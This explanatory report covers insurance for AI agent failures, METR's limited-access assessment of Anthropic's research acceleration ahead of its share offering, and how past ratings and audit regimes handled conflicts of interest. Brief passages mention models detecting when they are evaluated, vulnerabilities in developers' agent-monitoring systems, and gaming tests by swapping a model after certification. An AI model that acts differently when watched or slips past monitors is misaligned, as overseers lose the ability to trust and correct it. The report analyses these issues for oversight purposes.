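Insurers estimate hurricane losses by simulating thousands of storms over a map of the buildings they insure. An AI model would need the same four parts:

| Part | For a hurricane | For AI agents | What insurers have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Simulated storms | Faulty updates, outages, shared security flaws | A few real cases and expert scenarios |
| Exposure | Address and construction of each building | Model, version, cloud, tools and backup for each policyholder | Very little |
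| Damage | Loss at each wind speed | Loss per hour of outage or per wrong answer | Some outage data, little on wrong answers |
| Policy terms | Limits and exclusions | The same | Their own files, but courts have not tested the AI wording |

The modelling firm CyberCube has come closest to a dedicated approach. Its *AI Catastrophe Risk* proposes a framework that extends well beyond cyber losses. Artemis reports that CyberCube wants modellers to include failures of shared chips, clouds and model providers if AI becomes part of companies' core operations. Artemis also reports that insurers currently treat AI as something that worsens existing perils. A white paper from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which Bolivar summarises in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, warns that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across many industries at once. Neither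 publication gives an insurer a tested estimate of its one-in-200-year loss.

Lloyd's has worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies on detailed cyber catastrophe scenarios that include loss estimates. The trade body for Lloyd's underwriters has surveyed its members about possible AI losses. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues were still urging Lloyd's governing council to track the market's AI exposure, and modelling firms to begin building formal AI scenarios.

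The lack of exposure data may be the easiest gap to close. According to the same paper, nobody systematically tracks what share of agents rely on the same providers, clouds or tools. Insurers could ask on the application form which ones a company's agents use, though a company that buys an agent from a software vendor may not know which model it runs on.

Models of AI losses would still disagree even with better data. ICMIF, an association of mutual insurers, described a comparison of three leading cyber catastrophe models in which estimates of extreme losses differed widely. These differences remained after years of cyber modelling, so an insurer should be cautious about relying on any single model of AI losses.

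### Why excluding model failures requires logs

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from upstream failures, meaning faults in the foundation model itself, until they can price them. Such an exclusion is hard to apply because the same error can have several causes. If an airline's chatbot quotes a refund policy that does not exist, the model may have invented it, the airline's software may have supplied an old document, or the airline's instructions may have pushed the chatbot to answer when it should have passed the customer to an employee. The exclusion would apply only if the model invented the policy.

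To find out, a claims adjuster needs the exact instructions and question, the model version, any documents the system retrieved, the tools it used and the answer it gave. She can then ask the model the same question without the airline's software. This test may be inconclusive, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, or impossible, because the provider may have retired that version.

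Insurers normally have to prove that an exclusion applies. If the airline kept no logs, its insurer may have to pay for a model failure it meant to exclude. The insurer should therefore make logging a condition of the policy and check that the logging works before a loss occurs.

The exclusion also removes much of the cover customers want, since invented answers are among their main worries. Some insurers instead exclude only events in which one AI failure affects many customers at once. That keeps cover for isolated mistakes, but whether the airline gets paid then depends on what happened at other companies, which it cannot check. A cap on the insurer's total payment for one shared fault would be less harsh. In the worked example, with a cap of $100 million, the insurer would pay each of the 800 policyholders $125,000.

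### Mutuals and government backstops

Trout and colleagues propose that frontier AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. It would be similar to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which US nuclear operators own. Because each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, it would have a reason to insist on inspections and fund safety research. The members would also understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer does.

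Spreading risk through a mutual is difficult because there are few developers and they build similar systems. If five members contributed $2 billion each, the mutual could pay for one $10 billion accident. It could pay only a fifth of the total if a weakness common to all their models caused $10 billion of claims against each member. Competitors may also be reluctant to let one another's inspectors in.

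A government backstop pays losses above a level that private insurers can bear. The main argument for one is that insurers tend to withdraw after a disaster. After 9/11 they excluded terrorism, and airlines and builders could not meet the insurance requirements in their contracts until governments intervened. Governments also tend to rescue important industries even without a backstop, so agreeing the terms beforehand lets them charge a fee and require safety measures in return.

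The usual objection is moral hazard, because developers may take more risks if taxpayers cover the worst outcomes. Trout and colleagues concede that there is evidence of this in the US terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy. They prefer the nuclear arrangement, in which insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry pays about the next $13 billion, and the government pays last. The US government has made a modest profit from this arrangement, but that doesn't prove the fees were high enough, because no American accident has come close to the government's layer.

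A backstop would also benefit the companies calling for one, because AI developers could operate with less of their own money at risk and firms such as AIUC could arrange more cover. Trout and colleagues themselves expect private insurers to cope with catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars. The $800 million loss in the worked example is far below that, so faulty refund agents do not justify public money. The case for a backstop depends on much larger disasters that no insurer can yet price, such as an AI-enabled attack on a power grid.

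## Outside assessment of AI developers: METR and Anthropic's share offering

Shareholders in an AI developer bear the cost of disasters that insurers won't cover. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. People deciding in November 2026 whether to buy those shares also had an opinion from the nonprofit METR on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR had seen the company's internal data, and opinions from outsiders with such access are rare.

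Faster model improvement could help or hurt investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the prospectus as making AI-assisted research the core of the business plan. But Anthropic also warns that such research could advance its models faster than the company can develop safety measures, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*. Lenders also have a stake because Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute, according to thezvi.

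### What METR could see and publish

Anthropic invited METR to examine how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the work took place between 12 August and 29 October. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, staff surveys, and counts of the code the company produced. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

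According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length, METR got most of the data it asked for. But Anthropic controlled what it shared and withheld some relevant data that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics. METR could choose how to analyse the data it received.

METR accepts no payment from the developers it assesses, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Donors fund it, and developers give it access to their models and credits to run them. METR's *Updates* page lists about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August. METR can therefore operate without Anthropic's money, though it still needs the company's permission to see the data.

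METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information supporting them. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

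### Where "twice as fast" comes from

METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main evidence left in the public version is an index that combines many test scores into one number for each model. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document, according to thezvi. Access to unreleased models therefore changed the estimate only modestly.

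In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord disputes this interpretation of the scores. Ord argues that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Suppose the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points in the year after. If 5 of those 19 points came from the jump, the underlying rise would be 14 points, or 1.4 times the old rate.

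The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic left out, not on the test scores. He may be right, but Ord can't check that evidence. An investor can follow Ord's argument but can't see the best evidence for METR's conclusion, and she has to choose between the two.

Some of the other public evidence is weak. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Yet the models improved only twice as fast, which is odd if that estimate is right, unless something else was holding the research back. METR found no major bottleneck likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months, though its view changed several times as it received more data.

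METR also cautions that the index favours tasks that are easy to grade and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Both could make the acceleration look larger than it is. The first caveat matters more to investors because customers pay for a lot of work that nobody can grade automatically.

### What the August risk report left out

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes it as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. In its periodic risk reports, Anthropic states how close it is to that threshold.

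In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

In August Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The public report put the increase at "less than a factor of 2", Rodriguez writes, but METR got 1.97 using Anthropic's private data. The public statement was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate at 1.1, so it was nearly useless for estimating how soon Anthropic would reach the threshold.

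In its review of the August report, which it published on 5 November with its own assessment, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi had welcomed the August report as a sign of openness, presuming that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst. An outside reviewer with access to private data can test that presumption.

### What Anthropic told investors

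A company that wants to sell shares to the US public files a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic made its S-1 public in late October. In its first amendment to the filing, it said it "may imminently meet" the research threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, five days after METR's reports, it said it had met the threshold. Anthropic attributed this to "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not to what it had observed in current models.

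The day before, Anthropic had said in the documentation for its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. An investor who read only the model's documentation would still have got the wrong idea about the company.

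| Document | What an investor could learn | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | AI had sped up research by less than a factor of two | How much less |
| METR's review of that report, 5 November | The public version understated the acceleration | The private version |
| METR's own assessment, 5 November | Progress was about twice as fast, perhaps 1.3 to 3 times | Most of the strongest evidence |
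| Mythos 5.2 documentation, 9 November | Anthropic did not think this model met the threshold | A conclusion about the whole company |
| Second S-1 amendment, 10 November | Anthropic had decided that it met the threshold | What it would do next, and at what cost |

The public record doesn't show whether METR's work prompted the second amendment. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already said that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. Whether it had depends on whether the threshold counts the whole speed-up or only the part due to AI. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of the threshold. If it has tripled, AI's share would be enough to cross the threshold, at about 2.6 times the old rate.

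Anthropic had planned to protect its models better against theft, and to monitor its internal AI development, by the time it reached the threshold. According to Rodriguez, it has said only that it is evaluating the implications. An investor would want to know whether the extra security will be expensive and whether it could delay new models. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus tied customer usage, and therefore revenue, to frequent releases.

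### How METR's role differs from a financial auditor's

| | Financial auditor | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published accounting and auditing standards | METR's own questions and methods |
| Access | All the records it needs to reach an opinion | Most of what it requested |
| Liability | Buyers of the shares can sue over false audited accounts in a prospectus | Apparently none of this kind |
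| Publication | Its opinion appears in the prospectus, but its working papers stay private | Its conclusions appear in full, but the client can redact the evidence |
| Who pays | The audited company | Donors |

The lack of agreed criteria is the largest difference. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, mostly because bonds that convert into its shares had risen in value. Accounting rules govern how to record that change, so two competent accountants should arrive at similar figures. There are no comparable rules for measuring the acceleration of research, so Ord and METR can get 1.4 and 1.9 from the same scores.

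The main difference between an auditor's access and METR's is what happens when a company refuses it. The SEC generally won't accept annual accounts if the auditor couldn't see enough to give an opinion, so a company that withholds its records from its auditor usually can't sell its shares. Anthropic withheld some data from METR and could still go ahead with its offering. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the choice of external reviewers, their access, and redactions, but it is a company policy that Anthropic can revise.

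Financial auditors keep most of their evidence confidential, so keeping evidence private does not by itself make METR's work weaker than an audit. Investors accept an auditor's opinion partly because regulators inspect audit firms and shareholders can sue them, whereas METR can offer only its reputation.

METR has not always wanted to be compared to an auditor. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude and said confidentiality agreements gave it no right or responsibility to disclose what it found. Its right to publish conclusions about Anthropic in 2026 was a considerable improvement.

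### AVERI's levels of assurance

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants outside auditors to examine all the leading developers. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded it as a nonprofit. In January 2026 he and his co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers of an audit could tell how much to rely on it. In outline, they are:

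| Level | Access and method | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A short examination of particular systems, relying heavily on what the developer provides | Whether specific claims about those systems seem sound, if the developer is honest |
| 2 | Longer work with more internal information, including interviews and company-wide practices | Whether the company's practices support its claims, with moderate confidence |
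| 3 | Deep, continuing access and more independent checking of the developer's information | The same with high confidence, having ruled out many kinds of deception |
| 4 | Continuous verification designed to withstand deliberate deception | Enough for governments to rely on in a treaty |

AVERI regards the first level as roughly the best of current practice and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels require methods that researchers have not yet developed.

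METR's assessment of Anthropic seems to fall between the first and second levels. It resembles the second in drawing on eleven weeks of internal data and interviews, but METR examined a single question and relied on records that Anthropic supplied. After an earlier review of Anthropic, METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game them. Investors can therefore use the November estimate only if they assume that Anthropic was honest and provided reasonably complete data.

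The second level would serve most lenders and insurers well. They already rely to some extent on the honesty of borrowers and policyholders, and can sue or refuse to pay if lied to. They would benefit more from a wider scope, because a developer can lose money through a stolen model or a misbehaving agent even if the pace of its research does not change.

### What securities law requires

US law has no disclosure rule specifically for the dangers of advanced AI. A company selling shares must describe the material factors that make the investment risky, and a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on its probability and its size.

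Press reports put Anthropic's likely value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At the lower figure, a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that made the shares worthless is an expected loss of $1.5 billion, or 0.1% of the price. A one-in-50 chance is an expected loss of $30 billion, or 2%. Both risks are probably material, but investors would pay noticeably less for the shares if the chance were one in 50, and they can't get the probability from either METR's estimate or Anthropic's threshold.

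The law rewards companies for listing every danger they can think of. Anthropic's October filing has about 94 pages of risk factors. Wang and Soni counted roughly 80 pages in the earlier draft, compared with about 38 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Anthropic warns that its models may detect when someone is evaluating them, which bears directly on outside assessment.

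The State of AI says that Anthropic would give future plaintiffs a useful document if it described the danger of AI as starkly as its own staff do, but that its staff may contradict it in public if it plays the danger down. Evan Hubinger, one of its safety researchers, has put the chance that AI kills humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Securities law is poorly suited to that risk because its remedy is to compensate shareholders.

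It explains the threshold better. Courts have let investors sue companies for describing a risk as hypothetical after it had materialised, which gave Anthropic a reason to drop "may imminently meet" once it had made its decision. The legal protection that listed companies get for honest forecasts also doesn't cover initial share offerings, which may explain why Anthropic was so careful to separate what it expected from what it had observed.

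None of this requires a developer to hire an outside assessor or to include an assessor's findings in its prospectus. California's SB 53 comes closer by requiring large developers to disclose how far third parties were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, though a developer can comply by disclosing that none were involved.

### Whether anyone makes an assessment a condition

No lender, insurer or investor appears to have said publicly that it required an outside assessment of an AI developer before providing finance or cover. Insurers such as Armilla assess individual AI systems before covering them, which is a much smaller job than assessing a whole developer. AVERI hopes that insurers, investors and large customers will eventually create demand for company-wide audits.

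The 22 banks selling Anthropic's shares, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, perhaps have the best reason to ask for METR's full report. If a prospectus is misleading, buyers can sue the banks as well as the company, and the banks' main defence is that they investigated reasonably. Reading the report would have been an obvious step, but it is not public whether any of them did.

Ordinary shareholders will have little power to demand an assessment after the offering. The founders control a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. An investor who wants regular outside reviews therefore has to insist on them before buying, and only the largest investors have enough influence to do so.

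Lenders are better placed because they can write conditions into a contract. A bank financing a data centre for a developer could require an annual assessment by a reviewer it approves, and prompt notice when the developer crosses one of its own safety thresholds. The bank would have to decide in advance what happens after such a notice. Demanding immediate repayment would punish the developer for being candid, so a right to ask questions or to stop further drawings on the loan might work better.

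METR's tests of agent monitoring may be more useful to insurers than its estimate of acceleration. In 2026 METR tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. Each test took three weeks and revealed new vulnerabilities. Weak monitoring makes an agent's mistake more likely to grow into a large claim, and an insurer can ask whether the developer has fixed the vulnerabilities.

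### Why developers limit access, and what could help

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger that METR is worried about. The second argument is serious, though it also serves Anthropic's interest in protecting its trade secrets.

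Security is another reason. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and, later, systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer could reduce this risk by having reviewers work on its premises and computers, but it could then monitor what they look at.

METR's earlier reviews suggest less restrictive arrangements. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report, and METR publicly discussed the redactions. Readers couldn't see the missing passages, but they had an outsider's opinion on whether removing them was justified. When METR reviewed the February risk report, which relied on private evidence, it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, according to METR's *Updated Review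 of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

In early 2026 METR also assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could approve which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from exceptions it noted, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions. A public report based on a confidential review can therefore still include the main evidence, at least on questions where that evidence wouldn't help competitors build better models.

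Two further proposals would widen access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outside evaluators embedded in the leading developers, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he supports independent evaluators with access like an employee's. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. Lawmakers could then question the company about the evidence without publishing it, though investors would learn only what Congress chose to release.

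Lenders could read a full report under a confidentiality agreement. That wouldn't work for someone who wants to trade the shares, because trading on important private information can break insider-trading law. Shareholders need a public conclusion that is precise enough to use. A developer could commit to publishing its measured figure and the reviewer's estimate beside each safety threshold. If Anthropic had written "1.97" in August instead of "less than a factor of 2", the figure would not have shown rivals how to speed up their research, and investors would have known three months earlier how close the threshold was.

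## What earlier ratings and certificates show about independence

METR takes no money from the AI developers it assesses, whereas CoreWeave pays for its credit ratings and certified companies pay AIUC. Lenders and insurers have long relied on outside judgements that differ in who pays for them, such as bond ratings, electrical safety marks, crash tests, cybersecurity scores and security audits. Their history shows how much the source of the money matters and what else a reliable judgement needs.

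### Credit ratings before 2008

Investors originally paid for bond ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. In 1970 Moody's began charging borrowers for their ratings instead, an arrangement known as issuer-pays, and S&P followed in 1974. In a 2012 paper, the accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while only Moody's charged borrowers, then rose to match Moody's once S&P charged them too. The increase was in bonds that were expected to bring in larger fees or had weaker credit, where an agency had the most to gain from a generous rating.

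The conflict was stronger for mortgage securities because a few banks arranged most of the deals. Banks bundled mortgage bonds into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and divided each CDO into tranches that took losses in a set order. The last tranche to take losses usually had a AAA rating, and a larger AAA tranche generally meant more profit for the bank. A bank could ask several agencies how large a AAA tranche each would allow and hire the most generous, a practice known as ratings shopping.

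Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a top rating agency frequently allowed larger AAA tranches than its main model supported. For example, if the model supported $700 million of AAA debt in a $1 billion CDO and the agency allowed $800 million, investors bought $100 million of AAA debt that the agency's own model did not support. The CDOs that did worst in the model got the largest upward adjustments, and those with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Until April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA.

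Researchers disagree about how much shopping contributed. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if banks had dropped the stricter agencies. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA CDO tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by one. They argue that each agency loosened its judgement when its competitor was more lenient. The two studies cover different sets of securities, so both may be right. Either way, a second rating on a GPU loan is weak protection if the borrower pays for that one too.

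stories.finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* objects that S&P also kept its ratings too high when it reviewed old deals, where it had no issuer-pays incentive to do so. The article mainly blames the analysts' lack of skill. This isn't a clean test, because downgrading an old deal meant admitting a mistake and annoying a bank that would bring new ones. The article's other point is stronger: when regulators tie capital requirements to ratings, investors want high ratings too.

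After the crisis, US law required the SEC to inspect the rating agencies every year, the agencies to separate their sales staff from their analysts, and federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. Congress also asked the SEC to study a system that would assign agencies to structured deals, but the SEC never adopted one, and issuers still pay for their ratings.

Legal liability proved hard to impose. In 2010 Congress exposed rating agencies to lawsuits over ratings quoted in prospectuses. The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings, which stalled sales of some asset-backed bonds until the SEC waived the requirement to include one. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang later found that agencies rated corporate bonds lower after the reform and issued more false warnings, but their ratings were no more accurate. An agency that fears punishment can protect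 itself by rating bonds too low, which doesn't help a lender set a price.

### Underwriters Laboratories and fire grades for towns

American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 to address the new hazards of electricity. Trout and colleagues offer UL as a model for AI agents. Insurers funded it at first, but within a few decades manufacturers' fees covered its costs. UL therefore became an issuer-pays certifier too, with no obvious decline in its standards.

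UL probably stayed strict for several reasons. Insurers still had a say in running it and paid for fires caused by dangerous certified products. For most of the twentieth century, manufacturers had no comparable laboratory to switch to. UL also tested products against published standards and kept inspecting factories after certifying their products. Fire losses fell over the century, but building codes, sprinklers and heating also improved, so UL's contribution is hard to isolate.

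The inspections could fail. In 1980 the parent of Federal Pacific Electric, a large maker of circuit breakers, disclosed that Federal Pacific had obtained UL listings by deceptive means. Its breakers were already in millions of homes. A company can mislead an honest laboratory by submitting its best product for testing and selling a different one. An AI developer could do the same by changing an agent's model after a test.

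Insurers also grade whole towns. The Insurance Services Office, which wrote the standard AI exclusions, scores a town's fire protection and sells the results to insurers, and the town pays nothing. The score has four parts: up to 10 points for emergency communications, 50 for the fire department, 40 for the water supply and 5.5 for prevention. It then subtracts a penalty for imbalance:

*Penalty = 0.5 × |water points − 0.8 × fire department points|*

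Suppose a town gets 8 points for communications, 40 for its fire department, 20 for water and 4 for prevention, for a total of 72. The penalty is 0.5 × |20 − 32|, or 6, which lowers the score to 66. The town drops from Class 3 to Class 4, and some residents may pay more for insurance. More firefighters wouldn't help much, because the water supply is the weak point.

Trout and colleagues want a similar schedule for agents. The imbalance penalty would work well in it, since excellent logs are of little use if nobody can stop the agent. But an insurer needs claims data to check the schedule's weights. State Farm, which has a great many home policies, stopped using the town grades in most states and instead set prices using its own losses in each location.

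### Crash ratings by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety

The evidence is best for car crash ratings. US motor insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which buys most of the cars it tests from dealers, so a manufacturer can't prepare a special one. IIHS researchers have compared the ratings with deaths on the road:

| Crash test | How much lower a driver's risk of death is in a car rated good than in one rated poor |
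|---|---|
| Front, striking 40% of the car's width | 46% in frontal crashes |
| Side | 70% in crashes on the driver's side |
| Front, striking 25% of the width on the driver's side | 12% in frontal crashes |

IIHS was checking its own ratings, but it used the federal government's record of fatal crashes, which outsiders can also use. The studies also adjusted for differences such as car weight. The 12% figure suggests that a test can be independent and carefully run and still be a fairly weak guide to the outcome a buyer cares about.

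Insurers' funding also doesn't stop companies from designing for the test. IIHS introduced its 25% overlap crash test on the driver's side in 2012, and manufacturers strengthened that side. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating. IIHS then added a passenger-side test. AI developers can retrain a model much faster than a carmaker can redesign a frame, so an agent test would need to change more often.

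The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has a sister organisation that collects insurance claims by car model, so insurers can see whether a safety feature reduces what they pay. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar industry research body for AI. To copy the success of IIHS, insurers would have to pool claims and usage data as well as pay for tests.

### Cybersecurity ratings

Companies such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard rate a business's security from outside. They scan the internet for out-of-date software, badly configured servers and signs of infected computers. Insurers buy the ratings, as do companies checking their suppliers, but the rated businesses are often customers too.

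A University of Michigan team led by Yang Liu ran one of the more independent tests in 2015. They used 258 measurements of this kind to predict which organisations would suffer a security incident. Their model identified 90% of those that did and wrongly flagged 10% of those that did not. Some of the researchers had a startup in the field, which the credit-scoring company FICO bought a year later.

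These error rates can sound better than they are. If 200 of 10,000 companies (2%) have an incident in a year, the model flags 180 of the 200 and 980 of the other 9,800. Only about 16% of the flagged companies have an incident, so an insurer that refused every flagged company would turn away mostly good customers. But the rate among unflagged companies is about 0.2%, and that large a difference is very useful for setting prices.

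The rating companies took part in most of the other research. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan found in 2022 that 14 of Bitsight's measures were associated with incidents, using scores that Bitsight supplied. SecurityScorecard's own analysis found that companies with its lowest grade were 13.8 times as likely to have a breach as those with its highest. Because the studies agree, ratings and incidents are probably related, though the strength of the relationship is less certain. Larger companies also have more computers to scan and more breaches that become public.

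Insurers' questionnaires missed problems that a technical check would have found. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues analysed US cyber policies in 2019 and found that the application forms included little about companies' technical systems. Applicants' answers could also be wrong. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had been hit by ransomware. The manufacturer had stated that it required a second form of identification for access to its systems, but Travelers alleged that the manufacturer protected only its firewall this way. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

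An outside scan might not have caught that either, because much of a company's security can't be seen from the internet. An insurer therefore needs some access to the system itself and a contract that penalizes false answers. The need for access is even greater for agents than for networks.

### SOC 2 reports and the Delve case

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on how a company, often a software provider, protects its customers' data. A Type I report covers the design of the safeguards on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. A SOC 2 report is not a certification, as Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* points out, although companies advertise it as one. A report can include failures of the safeguards, which the reader has to weigh.

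The company being examined chooses and pays the auditor. Only licensed certified public accountant (CPA) firms can issue the reports, according to the compliance software company Secureframe. These firms must document their quality controls and undergo peer review, normally every three years, in which another accounting firm inspects a sample of their work (Cloud Security Alliance, 2024).

The auditor also chooses its own peer reviewer. The AICPA (2026), the US accountants' professional body that runs the peer review programme, publishes guidance on how to select one. According to the AICPA, the bodies that administer peer reviews carried out 177 checks on reviews and reviewers in 2024. Secureframe found 24,041 peer review records. If each record belongs to a different firm and each firm is reviewed every three years, there are about 8,000 reviews a year, and the administrators checked roughly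 2% of them.

Software vendors have strained this system. Dozens of them sell tools that collect evidence automatically, which saves auditors time, and some refer customers to accounting firms. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes vendors that promise results within weeks or even hours. An auditor that depends on a vendor for customers has a reason not to slow the process down. KPMG lists undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats to independence in these arrangements. The critics are mostly established accounting firms that lose business to cheaper ones, but their evidence is specific. One auditor said that any five reports from some firms are the same apart from the client's logo.

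In March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, a compliance startup that had raised $32 million, of fabricating evidence and writing conclusions that audit firms merely signed (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). Corporate Compliance Insights, which described the group's members as former customers, reported that they worked from a leaked spreadsheet and said 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical. Delve denied the accusations, which remain unproven.

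Auditors reuse standard text, so similar wording alone would not prove fraud, but identical results would be harder to explain. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests questioning reports that show no incidents at hundreds of organisations. Even if each of 494 companies had only a 1% chance of an incident, the chance that none had one would be under 1%. A peer reviewer who opened only one file might miss this pattern, which someone could spot in an afternoon by comparing files.

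The AICPA has since given reviewers similar advice. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that reviewing one file is often not enough. If the timelines look unreasonable, reviewers may now pick about five engagements led by different partners and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. That should catch copied work, but a determined firm could evade this check by varying the text. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that a customer who relied on a bad report may bear the consequences.

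### Who checks AI assurance firms

Outside accreditors already check the firms that certify AI management systems. The US accreditor ANAB approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba. Others have followed, including the accounting firm Aprio (CPA Practice Advisor, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*). Since July 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for certifiers, such as how much their auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take.

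The general rules for these certifiers also bar them from certifying a management system within two years of advising the company on it. AIUC is not subject to such a rule, and it gave a small customer hands-on help with its safeguards before certifying that customer. But following ISO/IEC 42006 would not give an insurer a failure rate.

AIUC continues to approve its own auditors. Sensiba (2026), previously only provisionally approved, announced its full accreditation on 4 November after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a maker of customer service software. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that the AICPA and AIUC had jointly created a certification for AI systems and agents. It is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to Journal of Accountancy. If auditors do this work under the AICPA's professional standards,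 the accounting profession's existing peer review could cover it. Reviewers could then check the accountants' evidence, but they would need different skills to judge whether AIUC's attacks on an agent were hard enough.

Britain plans to start with individual assessors rather than assurance firms. Its September 2025 roadmap for AI assurance proposed a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need, and possibly professional certification later. It also promised £11 million for research into new assurance methods. The government thought it was too early to accredit firms, because there were few settled standards to accredit them against. This caution seems sensible, but in the meantime insurers have to judge each firm themselves.

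In the United States, the nonprofit Fathom promotes licensed independent verifiers. Under its proposal, a government would set the outcomes it wants and license private organisations to check whether AI developers achieve them. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given developers that passed these checks some protection from lawsuits, but it stalled in committee.

Under such a system, developers would have a legal reason to want the certificate and could choose the most lenient verifier, much as banks did with rating agencies. The state could revoke a verifier's licence, but it would first have to learn that the verifier's clients were causing more harm than other verifiers' clients. A licensing law should therefore require verifiers to publish their results and report later incidents involving the systems they passed.

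### Payment by issuers, insurers, investors or a levy

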